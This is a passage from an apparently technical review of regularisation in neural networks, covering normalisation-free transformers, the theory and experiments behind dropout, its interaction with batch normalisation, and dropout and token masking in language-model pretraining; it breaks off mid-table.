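### Where normalisation-free training fails

Abouzeid (2026), in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, trained LLaMA-style models with a billion parameters on about a billion tokens. He compared AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with Muon, a newer optimiser that gives each update to a weight matrix roughly equal strength in all directions. These are the validation losses, averaged over three runs:

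| Layer | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| DyT | 4.20 | 3.54 |
| Derf | 4.19 | 4.29 |

With so few tokens for a model of this size, the higher losses almost certainly come from slower optimisation rather than overfitting. Under AdamW, the loss was about 0.3 higher, a much larger gap than the 0.01 that Zhu and colleagues found for DyT, but they trained on 200 times as many tokens and tuned $\alpha$. For networks of the same width, they found that starting values of 1.0 and 0.5 for $\alpha$ worked best, whereas Abouzeid used 0.5 and 0.3.

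Training Derf with Muon failed without crashing. Weights grew about twice as fast under Muon as under AdamW, and by step 950 Derf had flattened 83% of the activations in one of the last layers to nearly ±1, compared with 10% under AdamW. RMSNorm would have divided the larger activations by a larger number. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.3 cut Derf's loss under Muon to 3.51.

Two of Verma's six DyT runs with LLaMA-style models stayed near their initial loss. Replacing the SwiGLU feed-forward layer, which multiplies two signals together, with a related design that uses a different activation function stopped the failures. SwiGLU had apparently caused them by pushing activations into the flat part of $\tanh$.

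Depth is a further difficulty, and Alekseev derived why. On the way back through block $b$, the average squared gradient grows by a factor that depends on the slope of the normalisation layer or its replacement. The variance on the skip connection is proportional to $b$. Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation, so its squared slope falls as $1/b$. A $\tanh$ is steep only near zero, and the share of activations that land there falls as $1/\sqrt{b}$, which is slower. With some constant $a$, the growth over $B$ blocks is roughly

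$$\prod_{b=1}^{B}\left(1 + \frac{a}{b}\right) \sim B^{a} \quad \text{(layer normalisation)}, \qquad \prod_{b=1}^{B}\left(1 + \frac{a}{\sqrt{b}}\right) \sim e^{2a\sqrt{B}} \quad \text{(tanh)}$$

up to factors that grow more slowly. If $a = 0.5$ in both cases, 100 blocks enlarge the squared gradient about 11 times with layer normalisation and about 6,200 times with $\tanh$. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces $a$ for $\tanh$. Depth doesn't seem to be why larger LLaMA models need smaller starting values, though, since Zhu and colleagues found that the best value falls with width and hardly depends on depth.

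The theory describes only the start of training and assumes that attention weights are uniform. Alekseev's experiments agree with it qualitatively. Vision transformers with Derf trained more slowly as he added blocks, and the deepest ones failed to train, while pre-norm models learned at about the same speed at every depth. With smaller values of $\alpha$, training failed only at greater depths, but $\alpha = 0.1$ slowed learning considerably. These were single short runs on CIFAR-100.

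Several proposed remedies bring back some measurement of the activations' size. Abouzeid divided most of Derf's input by a running estimate of its standard deviation, which removed 84% of the deficit under Muon. Byun and colleagues scaled the input of $\tanh$ by its measured spread once per block. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026), fixed linear maps gradually replace the ordinary normalisation layers inside the network's blocks during training. The network keeps its final normalisation layer, which controls the size of the vector used to make predictions, because removing it as well makes training more fragile.

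## How dropout regularises a network

Dropout deliberately adds noise to training, which batch normalisation does only as a side effect. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 and reported lower test errors on MNIST and on TIMIT, a set of speech recordings. In 2014 Srivastava and colleagues extended the results to larger image sets, text classification and genetics.

Dropout is meant to stop units from co-adapting, because a group of units that is useful only as a whole may fit the training examples by chance. Dropout often removes a unit's partners, so the unit has to be useful in many different combinations.

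Dropout was also designed to give the benefit of averaging many models without training each one separately. A network with $n$ units that can be dropped contains $2^n$ thinned networks, which all share weights. At inference, the full network approximates the average of their predictions, and an average usually has a smaller error than the individual predictions.

### How much the averaging contributes

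The full network gives the exact average only if its output is linear in the dropped activations. For example, a ReLU unit that receives an activation of 3 with weight 1 and an activation of 2 with weight −1 outputs 1 without dropout. With a dropout rate of 0.5, surviving activations double, so the four equally likely outputs are 2 (both survive), 6 (only the first), 0 (only the second) and 0 (neither). Their average is 2, twice the output of the full network.

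When dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, the full network's loss is never larger than the average loss of the thinned networks, because the class scores are linear in the dropped activations and cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores. Mianjy and Arora (2020), in *On Convergence and Generalization of Dropout Training*, use the same argument for a related loss. They also trained convolutional networks on MNIST with dropout on the top hidden layer. At a dropout rate of 0.8, they compared the full network's accuracy with that of each of 100 random thinned networks. The thinned networks were clearly less accurate when the layer was narrow, but came close to the full network as the layer grew to 100,000 units.

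So averaging at inference can improve little in very wide layers, and most of dropout's benefit there must come from its effect on the weights during training.

### The penalty in a linear model

A linear model shows exactly which weights dropout favours. Let the prediction be $\sum_j w_j x_j$, and write $q = 1-p$ for the probability that dropout keeps an input. Dropout replaces $x_j$ with $r_j x_j/q$, where $r_j$ is the random switch from the definition of dropout. The factor $r_j/q$ has mean 1 and variance $q(1-q)/q^2 = (1-q)/q$. The expected squared error of a random prediction equals the squared error of its mean plus its variance, and because the switches are independent, the variances of the terms add up:

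$$\mathbb{E}\Big(y - \sum_j w_j \frac{r_j}{q} x_j\Big)^2 = \Big(y - \sum_j w_j x_j\Big)^2 + \frac{1-q}{q}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2$$

The last term is the dropout penalty, which is explicit regularisation, like the penalty from batch noise. It is the variance of the thinned networks' predictions, so training with dropout pushes those predictions closer together.

With inputs of (1, 1) and $q = 0.5$, the weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) both predict 2 without dropout. Under dropout, the weights (2, 0) predict 4 or 0 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 4. The weights (1, 1) predict 4, 2, 2 or 0, all equally likely, which gives a variance of 2. The penalty equals the variance, so dropout favours spreading the weight over both inputs.

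Dropout also shrinks predictions, but less when several inputs carry the same information. If a single input determines $y$, minimising the expected loss gives a prediction of $qy$, which is half the correct value at $q = 0.5$. With two identical inputs at the same $q$, the prediction is two thirds of $y$, and with ten it is ten elevenths. More training data doesn't remove this bias, because the penalty is part of every example's expected loss.

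Averaged over the training set, the coefficient of $w_j^2$ in the dropout penalty is proportional to the mean square of input $j$, so the penalty is a form of weight decay that adapts to the scale of the data. If a length is converted from metres to centimetres, the input becomes 100 times larger, and the weight that gives the same output becomes 100 times smaller. The dropout penalty stays the same, while the ordinary weight decay penalty on that weight falls by a factor of 10,000.

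### Penalties that depend on the data

In 2013, Wager, Wang and Liang extended this analysis to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. The penalty is no longer exact, but a second-order expansion of the loss gives a close relative. If $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability for example $i$, the penalty is approximately

$$\frac{1-q}{2q}\sum_j w_j^2 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\,x_{ij}^2$$

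The factor $\hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)$ is 0.25 when the predicted probability is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. Dropout therefore penalises a large weight about 25 times as much on the first kind of example as on the second. In text classification, a rare word has $x_{ij} = 0$ in most documents, so dropout hardly penalises its weight, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises it as heavily as a common word's.

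Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control*, worked out the penalty for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, squared error and dropout on that layer. The derivation is the same as in the linear case, with the activations $a_j$ in place of the inputs:

$$\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_j \|u_j\|^2\,\overline{a_j^2}$$

Here $u_j$ is the vector of outgoing weights of unit $j$, and $\overline{a_j^2}$ is that unit's mean squared activation on the training set. Because the network learns its activations, it can now lower the penalty by changing its features as well as its output weights.

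Arora, Bartlett and colleagues used this formula to argue that dropout prevents co-adaptation, which Helmbold and Long had denied in a 2017 paper. They measured each unit's contribution to the output as $|u_j|$ times its root mean square activation, and then how evenly the total is divided among the units. In the linear example, their measure of evenness is 0.71 for the weights (2, 0) and reaches its maximum of 1 for (1, 1). In networks trained to tell the digits 4 and 7 apart, higher dropout rates gave more even contributions. This is good evidence that dropout evens out the units' contributions, but weaker evidence that it prevents co-adaptation in the original sense, because two units can contribute equally and still be useless without each other.

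The penalty isn't always useful. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues note that in a deep linear network with a single output, dropout amounts to scaling down the whole prediction. Dropout does more in matrix completion, which fills in missing entries such as film ratings. A standard model gives each user and each film a vector of numbers, called factors, and predicts a rating as the dot product of the two vectors. Dropping the same factor from both vectors penalises the weighted trace norm, and this penalty favours matrices built from few independent patterns.

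This was tested on MovieLens, a dataset of 10 million ratings of 11,000 films. The table shows root mean square errors on test ratings, averaged over 50 runs. The early-stopped column shows the best point of each SGD run, chosen using the test set, which gives SGD an unfair advantage.

| Factors | SGD, end of training | SGD, stopped early | Dropout | Best dropout rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.1 |
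| 70 | 0.832 | 0.790 | 0.776 | 0.3 |
| 110 | 0.843 | 0.787 | 0.774 | 0.3 |
| 190 | 0.847 | 0.784 | 0.772 | 0.4 |

SGD without dropout lowered the training error fastest. Raising the dropout rate increased the training error but narrowed the gap between training and test error, and test error was lowest at a rate that balanced these two effects. In this experiment, dropout improved generalisation even though it made optimisation worse. The best rate rose with the number of factors, as expected if larger models need more regularisation.

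### Separating the penalty from the noise

The penalty describes the average over all possible dropout masks, but each update uses only one random mask per example. This makes the gradient noisy, and the noise might regularise the network separately from the penalty. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separated the two effects by drawing $k$ masks per example and averaging the losses. Increasing $k$ leaves the expected objective unchanged but divides the variance of the dropout noise in the gradient by $k$, so the results would not depend on $k$ if only the penalty mattered.

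The experiments used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read text one token at a time, and two small text collections, Penn Treebank (0.9 million tokens) and WikiText-2 (2.1 million). Validation results worsened markedly as $k$ rose. Even with 32 masks, though, the networks overfitted less than without dropout.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the missing noise was responsible by adding it back. They took the difference between the gradients under two independent masks, which has mean zero, scaled it to replace the lost variance, and added it to the averaged gradient. With $k = 4$, this restored the performance of ordinary dropout. The test is convincing because the added noise doesn't change the expected objective.

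Wei and colleagues then tried to replace dropout altogether. For a layer with activations $h_j$, the second-order expansion gives a penalty of approximately

$$\frac{1-q}{2q}\sum_j h_j^2\, J_j^\top H J_j$$

The vector $J_j$ shows how each output changes with $h_j$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. (In a linear model with squared error, $J_j = w_j$ and $H = 2$, which gives the earlier penalty.) For cross-entropy, $H$ gives most weight to words to which the model assigns intermediate probabilities. The table shows the best perplexity on the Penn Treebank validation set. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy per token, so lower is better.

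| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No dropout | about 120 |
| Weight decay, tuned | 112.0 |
| Penalty with all outputs weighted equally, tuned | 108.8 |
| Penalty | 84.5 |
| Dropout | 73.8 |
| Penalty and artificial gradient noise | 73.0 |

The penalty and the noise together match dropout. Measured by cross-entropy loss, the penalty alone provides roughly 70% of the improvement over training without dropout, and the noise provides the rest. Making every output less sensitive to the activations barely helps, so the weighting by $H$ is essential. Replacing dropout with the penalty and noise is not a practical improvement, because it made training about three times slower.

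The noise matters less with more data. Wei and colleagues trained a transformer on WikiText-103, which has 103 million tokens, and obtained perplexities of 23.4, 23.1 and 23.1 with one, two and four masks per example. The noise had stopped helping, but the penalty, used without dropout, still reduced perplexity from 29.5 to 24.1. On a fifth of the data, one and two masks gave almost the same result, and four masks were 1.4 points worse. It is still unclear why gradient noise improves generalisation, and Wei and colleagues describe this as a major open question for SGD too.

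### Condensed weights and flatter minima

In *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, Zhang and Xu (2022) asked what kind of network the penalty favours. They derived the same penalty for dropout on the last hidden layer, and a second term equal to a quarter of the learning rate times the mean squared length of the gradient. They call both terms implicit, but the penalty changes the expected loss, so it is explicit in Wei and colleagues' sense.

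A network trained without dropout on the first 1,000 images of MNIST reached 79% test accuracy. Training with dropout, or with the explicit penalty in its place, gave over 88%. The gradient term added little, whereas noise made a large difference in the LSTM results. The relative importance of the two effects probably depends on the training set-up, since the gradient term is proportional to the learning rate, and Zhang and Xu used small learning rates and a different task.

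Dropout has been found to make weights condense, meaning that the incoming weights of many units line up in a few shared directions. Suppose two units must together produce the outputs $o^*$ on the training examples, so that $o_1 + o_2 = o^*$. Dropout's penalty is proportional to $\|o_1\|^2 + \|o_2\|^2$. Any part of $o_1$ that is not in the direction of $o^*$ has to be cancelled by $o_2$, which raises the penalty without improving the fit. The penalty is smallest when both units produce the same output, $o_1 = o_2 = o^*/2$. A condensed network computes the same function as a narrower one, so its effective complexity is lower.

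To test this, Zhang and Xu trained networks of 1,000 tanh units to imitate a network of two units. They initialised the weights in a way that normally keeps them near their starting values. The networks trained with dropout generalised well once they had more than six training examples (the two-unit network has six free parameters), while those trained without it generalised badly. In a similar curve-fitting task, the noise of SGD with batches of two didn't make the weights condense, so condensation seems to depend on the dropout penalty and not just on any noise.

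Zhang and Xu also shifted the weights of trained networks a short way in random directions and found that the training loss rose more slowly in networks trained with dropout. Dropout should have this effect, because deleting an activation is equivalent to deleting all the weights that leave that unit, so the network is trained to keep its loss low while its weights change at random. The flatter minima therefore confirm what dropout does, but they don't independently show why it improves generalisation.

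The accuracy gains in these experiments ranged from 0.6 points on MNIST (98.1% to 98.7%) to 20.6 points for a residual network on CIFAR-100 (34.1% to 54.7%). The CIFAR-100 networks used full-batch gradient descent, which lacks the noise of mini-batches, so the larger gain may not carry over to ordinary training.

### Interactions between inputs

In *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021) describe the preference in terms of the learned function instead of its weights. An interaction is an effect of several inputs together that no smaller group of them can explain. With 25 inputs there are 300 possible pairs, 2,300 triples and 12,650 groups of four, so a flexible network can easily find high-order interactions that fit the training data by chance.

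A product of $k$ inputs survives dropout only if all $k$ survive, which has probability $q^k$. Suppose the true effect is such a product, $f$. After rescaling, the network sees $f/q^k$ with probability $q^k$ and 0 otherwise. If the model multiplies what it sees by a coefficient $c$, its expected squared error is

$$f^2\left(1 - 2c + \frac{c^2}{q^k}\right)$$

which is smallest at $c = q^k$. At $q = 0.5$, dropout therefore shrinks the effect of a single input to 50% of its true size, a pair to 25% and a group of four to 6%. Lengerich and colleagues prove a version of this for more general functions and show that gradients from high-order interactions shrink in the same way, so the network learns them more slowly.

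They tested the prediction on pure noise, using 1,500 examples with 25 random inputs and a random target, so any effect a network learned was spurious. Dropout on the inputs or the hidden units reduced the total size of these effects, especially high-order interactions. Weight decay had a similar but much weaker effect, and when they strengthened it enough to have a comparable effect, the networks learned constant functions.

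Dropout should do harm when the data contain real high-order interactions. On New York bicycle hire data, where demand depends on combinations such as hour and weekday, the best dropout rate was 0. Lengerich and colleagues also added $k$ random features to a set of newsgroup posts, and assigned a post to a new class only when all $k$ exceeded 0.5. The best rate fell from 0.375 for $k = 1$ to 0.25 for $k = 2$ and 0.125 for $k = 3$, as predicted. However, the share of posts in the new class also fell, from a half to an eighth, so the order of the interaction wasn't the only thing that changed.

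The rule applies less directly to dropout on hidden units, where $k$ counts units instead of inputs. A single hidden unit can combine many inputs, and dropout keeps or deletes the whole combination. This may explain the common advice to use higher rates in later layers, where the network has already built its features and mainly adds up the evidence from them.

### What the bounds prove

Several theorems limit the test error of networks trained with dropout, but only for simple networks. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues cover one hidden layer of ReLU units, a single output and squared error. They define $\alpha$ as an upper limit on the sum of the units' contributions to the output, which dropout keeps small. With probability $1-\delta$, the generalisation gap is then at most about

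$$16\,\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d}{\beta n}} + 12\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for $n$ training examples that vary in $d$ independent directions. The constant $\beta$, at most ½, measures how much of the signal survives the ReLU in the worst case. Earlier bounds assumed a limit on the weights themselves, which dropout doesn't guarantee. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues show that the dropout penalty can stay small while the weights become arbitrarily large.

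The theorem's bound on the gap is too large to be useful in practice. A network needs $\alpha$ of at least 1 to reproduce labels of +1 and −1. With 60,000 examples, 100 directions and $\beta = ½$, the bound is about 1 at 95% confidence, which is also the squared error from always predicting 0. The theorem is more useful for comparing networks. In the paper's digit experiments, networks with a smaller $\alpha$ also had a smaller gap.

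Mianjy and Arora prove that the test error falls roughly as $1/T$ after $T$ training steps. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, fixed output weights and a new example at every step. It also assumes that the classes are separable by a margin $\gamma$ using features of the untrained network, and that the hidden layer is wide enough for the weights to stay close to their initial values. The layer must have more than $2{,}401/\gamma^6$ units, which is 2.4 billion for a margin of 0.1.

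The same guarantee holds for every dropout rate up to a maximum, including zero, so it shows that dropout doesn't prevent a very wide network from learning, but not that dropout improves generalisation. The theory does add a similar guarantee for the thinned networks, in line with the MNIST experiment.

### An exact theory for small networks

In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) calculate typical performance, rather than the worst case that bounds describe. They train a "student" network with one hidden layer on labels from a fixed "teacher" network of the same type, with random noise added. When the number of inputs is very large, a few quantities, such as how closely each student unit aligns with each teacher unit, describe the whole training process. These quantities follow exact differential equations, whose solutions closely matched a simulation with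 50,000 inputs.

In the main example, the teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two. Each student unit learns the teacher's weights plus some random error. When the network adds the two units' outputs, independent errors partly cancel but shared errors remain. Without dropout, both units learn from the same examples and pick up similar errors. When dropout left each unit active only 68% of the time, their errors were less correlated. Each unit matched the teacher less closely because it received fewer updates, but the overall test error was still lower.

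This fits with the condensation that Zhang and Xu observed. Dropout seems to encourage the useful kind of sharing between units, where they share the signal, and discourage the harmful kind, where they share errors. Distinguishing the two also makes the original idea of co-adaptation more precise.

Mori and Mignacco found that the best dropout rate rises with the amount of label noise, and that without noise it is best to drop hardly any units. Too much dropout also does damage in networks with several teacher units. The student units normally start out alike and later specialise, each matching a different teacher unit, but above a critical dropout rate they never specialise.

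Because the student sees a new example at every step, it can't memorise a training set, and its expected loss on the next example is already a test loss. Dropout therefore has no generalisation gap to close in this model. It helps by averaging out errors that noisy updates leave in the weights, and a smaller learning rate also reduces those errors. Early in training, the formula for the best dropout rate gives zero when the learning rate is small enough. The theory explains one way dropout can lower test error, but it leaves out the overfitting to a fixed training set that dropout was meant to prevent.

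### Dropout before batch normalisation

Dropout preserves the mean of each activation but not its variance. If an activation has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, its variance with dropout on is

$$\frac{v + \mu^2}{q} - \mu^2 = v + \frac{1-q}{q}\,(v + \mu^2)$$

A batch normalisation layer after dropout records this larger variance during training. At inference, dropout is off and the variance returns to $v$, but the layer still divides by the recorded standard deviation. With $\mu = 0$, $v = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the recorded variance is 2, so the normalised output has a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 1. With $\mu = 1$, the output's standard deviation is 0.58.

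Usually a linear layer lies between the two. The extra variance is then $\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_j w_j^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$, which is the dropout penalty again. Its size relative to the original variance depends on how the activations vary together. For example, with $q = 0.5$ and 100 activations of mean 0 and variance 1, each with a weight of 0.01, dropout doubles the variance of the weighted sum if the activations are independent but adds only 1% if they are identical.

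The error can build up over several layers, because each one receives inputs that are already too small. If the activations are independent with mean zero, ten layers that each shrink the signal to 0.71 of its proper size leave about 3% of it. This can change the prediction at inference, because the learned shifts $\beta$ don't shrink with the signal and so have too much influence. If everything shrank by the same factor, the same class would still score highest.

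Placing dropout after the last batch normalisation layer avoids the mismatch. Another remedy is to pass the training set through the trained network with dropout off and record the means and variances again. Layer normalisation and RMSNorm don't have this problem, because they store no statistics from training.

The mismatch can also mislead researchers studying the effect of dropout, because it raises the training loss measured in evaluation mode, which can look like underfitting. If the loss falls after they re-record the statistics with dropout off, the mismatch caused at least part of the apparent underfitting.

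## When dropout helps and when it hurts

Dropout worsens the fit to the training data but narrows the generalisation gap, so it should help most when a network overfits. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* by searching for the best dropout rate for vision transformers trained on different amounts of ImageNet data and with different model sizes. The best rate was higher with less data or a larger model, and fell to zero with enough data or a small enough model.

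They also found an exception. A short period of dropout at the start of training can improve the fit to the training data.

### Dropout only at the start

Liu, Xu and colleagues call a network underfitting if it does better without ordinary dropout. They trained several such image classifiers, with 5 to 20 million parameters, using dropout only in the first part of training. In the table, ViT-T and Swin-F are transformers and Mixer-S is a related network without attention. The last two rows come from runs twice as long, with weaker augmentation.

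| Network | Test accuracy, no dropout | Test accuracy, dropout throughout | Test accuracy, early dropout | Training loss, no dropout | Training loss, dropout throughout | Training loss, early dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.9% | 67.9% | 74.3% | 3.443 | 3.885 | 3.394 |
| Mixer-S | 71.0% | 67.1% | 71.3% | 3.635 | 4.058 | 3.591 |
| Swin-F | 74.3% | 71.6% | 74.7% | 3.411 | 3.717 | 3.378 |
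| ViT-T, longer | 76.3% | 71.5% | 76.7% | 3.033 | 3.437 | 2.991 |
| Swin-F, longer | 76.1% | 73.5% | 76.6% | 2.989 | 3.305 | 2.966 |

Early dropout lowers the final training loss in every row, so it improves optimisation. The comparison with no dropout is fair because both networks finish training with dropout off. The losses for dropout throughout may include dropout noise, but the fall in test accuracy shows that using dropout throughout does harm the network.

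The gains in test accuracy are small, at 0.3 to 0.5 points, compared with a typical spread of 0.14 points between runs. The researchers also chose the early dropout rate from three candidates, which slightly favours early dropout. The length of the early phase mattered little. In the longer ViT-T runs it was normally 50 of 600 epochs, but anything from 5 to 300 epochs helped.

### How dropout could improve the gradient

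To explain the lower training loss, Liu, Xu and colleagues compared a ViT-T trained without dropout and one trained at a rate of 0.1. The dropout network had smaller gradients, yet its weights moved further from their starting point. Small steps can cover more ground if their directions agree. A hundred steps of length 1 in random directions end about 10 units from the start, while a hundred steps of length 0.5 in one direction cover 50. (With AdamW, the optimiser used here, smaller gradients need not mean smaller steps.)

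They measured the agreement with the cosine distance between two gradients:

$$d(g_i, g_j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}\right)$$

The distance between two gradients is 0 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The gradient direction variance is the average distance between pairs of mini-batch gradients at one point in training. The gradient direction error is the average distance from a mini-batch gradient to the gradient computed on the whole training set with dropout off.

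For roughly the first 1,000 steps, both quantities were lower in the dropout network. After that, its gradients had the larger error. Over the first 1,500 steps, dropout reduced the average error by 13.6% with AdamW, 9.3% with SGD and 6.7% with SGD and momentum. In Swin-F, the reduction was 17.4%.

Dropout can make mini-batch gradients less variable but more biased. An ordinary mini-batch gradient is noisy but correct on average, whereas dropout uses the gradient of a thinned network, which may point in the wrong direction even on average. If dropout raised the squared bias from 0 to 0.2 and cut the variance from 1.0 to 0.6 (invented numbers), the total squared error would fall from 1.0 to 0.8. Once dropout no longer lowers the variance, it only adds bias, which is a reason to switch it off.

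It is less clear why the variance falls, since random masks add noise to the gradient, as Wei and colleagues showed. The measurements compare two separate training runs, whose weights differ after the first step. Gradients from different batches may agree more in the dropout network because it is at an earlier stage of learning. Measuring the gradients of one set of weights with dropout on and off would separate the effect of the masks from that of the differing weights.

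The batch-size results do support the explanation that early dropout helps by reducing gradient noise. Larger batches have less of this noise, and early dropout no longer gave a meaningful benefit at a batch size of 8,192. Early dropout also gave no benefit in ViT-B, a larger network that does better with ordinary dropout.

### Regularising only later

For networks that overfit, Liu, Xu and colleagues applied regularisation only after the first 50 epochs. They call this late dropout, but their main experiments used stochastic depth, which skips whole residual blocks and worked much better than ordinary dropout in these networks.

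| Network | Stochastic depth | Test accuracy | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 77.0% | 2.255 |
| ViT-B | Throughout | 81.6% | 2.817 |
| ViT-B | Late | 82.3% | 2.808 |
| Mixer-B | None | 76.0% | 2.468 |
| Mixer-B | Throughout | 78.0% | 2.810 |
| Mixer-B | Late | 78.6% | 2.865 |

The late version improved test accuracy, although training loss barely changed for ViT-B and was higher for Mixer-B. The gain therefore seems to come from better generalisation, unlike the gain from early dropout. These results don't show that ordinary dropout would help in the same way.

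### One pass through the data

Language models usually see much of their training text only once in pretraining. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a dropout rate of 0.1, but later developers mostly abandoned dropout. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-3, PaLM, LLaMA, Chinchilla and Gopher among the large models without it, and names Galactica, which made four passes through its data, as an exception.

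*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) also says that large language models are no longer pretrained with dropout. The evidence for individual models can be indirect. LLaMA's developers, for example, don't report using it. The models named in these two papers date from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show what the developers of the newest models do.

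Liu, Bauer and Manning tested dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on two kinds of language model. They trained BERT-base, which fills in masked words, on 10 billion tokens. They also trained two Pythia models, which predict the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In addition, they tried early dropout, which is applied only during the first 35% of training.

The models without dropout did best on every measure. They had lower loss on held-out text, and the Pythia models were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. After fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), BERT without dropout answered questions more accurately and was marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Higher dropout rates did more harm, and early dropout was also worse than no dropout.

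In a single pass, the model trains on each batch only once, so there is hardly any generalisation gap to close. The higher held-out loss with dropout therefore mostly reflects worse optimisation. In Mori and Mignacco's model, however, dropout could lower the test error even though every example was new.

Fine-tuning is different because it often makes several passes over a small dataset. Liu, Bauer and Manning used dropout when they fine-tuned BERT, even for the versions pretrained without it, at a rate of 0.15 on the sentence-pair task. They didn't compare fine-tuning with and without dropout, so their choice shows what they considered standard practice but not whether dropout helps.

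### Why the results on early dropout differ

Early dropout helped small image classifiers but harmed language models, although ordinary dropout harmed both. Underfitting alone therefore doesn't predict whether early dropout will help. The length of the dropout phase probably doesn't explain the difference either, since on ImageNet it could take up half the run.

The number of passes over the training data may explain more. An image classifier trains on every image hundreds more times after early dropout ends, which can correct what it learned badly. A language model trained in a single pass uses the first 35% of its data only once, with dropout on.

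Dropout may also have had little gradient noise to reduce in the language models, because each batch averages over predictions for a very large number of tokens. This would fit the ImageNet results, where dropout lost its benefit at large batch sizes. Or the dropout rate may have been too high, since early dropout in ViT-T was highly sensitive to the rate, and a lower one might have done less harm to the language models. Measuring the gradient direction error during language-model training would help decide between these explanations.

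### Editing what a model has learned

Liu, Bauer and Manning also asked whether dropout affects how easily researchers can change a fact stored in a model. If dropout makes a network keep several copies of a fact, an edit has to alter all of them. They assigned new, randomly chosen objects to facts and tried to make BERT produce those objects in differently worded sentences.

One editing method, MEND, converts the gradient for a desired change into an edit of the weights. When the models had enough pretraining, MEND succeeded more often on the one without dropout. The other method, ReFT, changes the model's internal activations and worked equally well with and without dropout.

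The difference for MEND was statistically significant across five seeds, but it doesn't establish that dropout creates extra copies of facts. The model without dropout was also better at predicting text, and a better model may be easier to edit for other reasons. The experiments covered only BERT.

### Many passes through the data

Overfitting returns when a language model trains repeatedly on a small collection of text. Xue and colleagues trained T5-Base for one pass over about 34 billion tokens and for 256 passes over about 134 million tokens, so the total amount of training was the same. The table shows how often the model correctly predicted masked tokens in new text.

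| Training data | No dropout | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens, 1 pass | 64.5% | 63.6% |
| 134 million tokens, 256 passes | 61.7% | 62.9% |

Dropout lowered accuracy by 0.9 points with ample data and raised it by 1.2 points with repeated data. This gain recovered less than half of the 2.8 points lost to repetition.

In the largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy still slipped late in training with a dropout rate of 0.1, and 0.2 or 0.3 worked best. In a mid-sized T5 model, switching dropout on only after the first 6% of training gave about the same final accuracy as using it throughout, with faster progress at the start. When data are repeated, dropout therefore seems least necessary early in training.

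Xue and colleagues concluded that dropout was the only common regulariser that helped much, but they tested the alternatives by adding them to dropout. Weight decay made training fail when combined with dropout, so their experiment does not show how well it would work alone.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that strong enough weight decay can work very well alone. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens, tuning the learning rate, number of passes and weight decay for each size. The best weight decay rose from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest, compared with the usual 0.1. The best number of passes was 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones.

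The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one with ordinary weight decay, but the loss fell steadily as models grew once weight decay was tuned. In a normalised network, weight decay also changes the effective learning rate, and these experiments don't separate that effect from the effect of penalising large weights.

Averaging several models improved the results further. A single 300-million-parameter model with tuned weight decay had a validation loss of 3.57, while an average of eight such models had 3.32. Dropout was meant to approximate this averaging with less computation, but Kim and colleagues didn't include dropout in their main experiments. Eight models take eight times as much computation to train and run. Training one model of the same size on a mixture of the original text and text generated by the eight models preserved most of the benefit, with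 a loss of 3.36.

### Dropping tokens instead of activations

Another way to regularise repeated training is to hide parts of the text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, add a second loss on a copy $\tilde{x}$ of the text $x$ with some tokens masked:

$$L = L_{\text{next token}}(x) + \lambda\,L_{\text{next token}}(\tilde{x})$$

The model still predicts the next token in both copies, but in the masked copy it can't always rely on the exact sequence it has memorised. The method needs two forward passes per batch and adds no computation at inference.

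Their experiments show how much the result depends on the baseline. With 100 million tokens and a weight decay of 0.1, an ordinary 257-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.88. A masked diffusion model, which learns by filling in randomly masked tokens, reached 3.60, so masking appeared to lower the loss by at least 0.28. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model reached 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48. Most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage therefore came from weak regularisation of the ordinary model. The results don't establish which model is better, because the diffusion figures are upper bounds on that model's true loss.

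Masking still helped after Xu and colleagues had tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each model size. It lowered the loss by about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion, from 3.347 to 3.317. At every size, the masked run had the lower loss in all five matched pairs. At 200 to 400 million tokens, they estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

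Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, report larger gains. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens for at least 100 epochs and recorded its lowest validation loss:

| Change to the training text | Lowest loss | Epoch |
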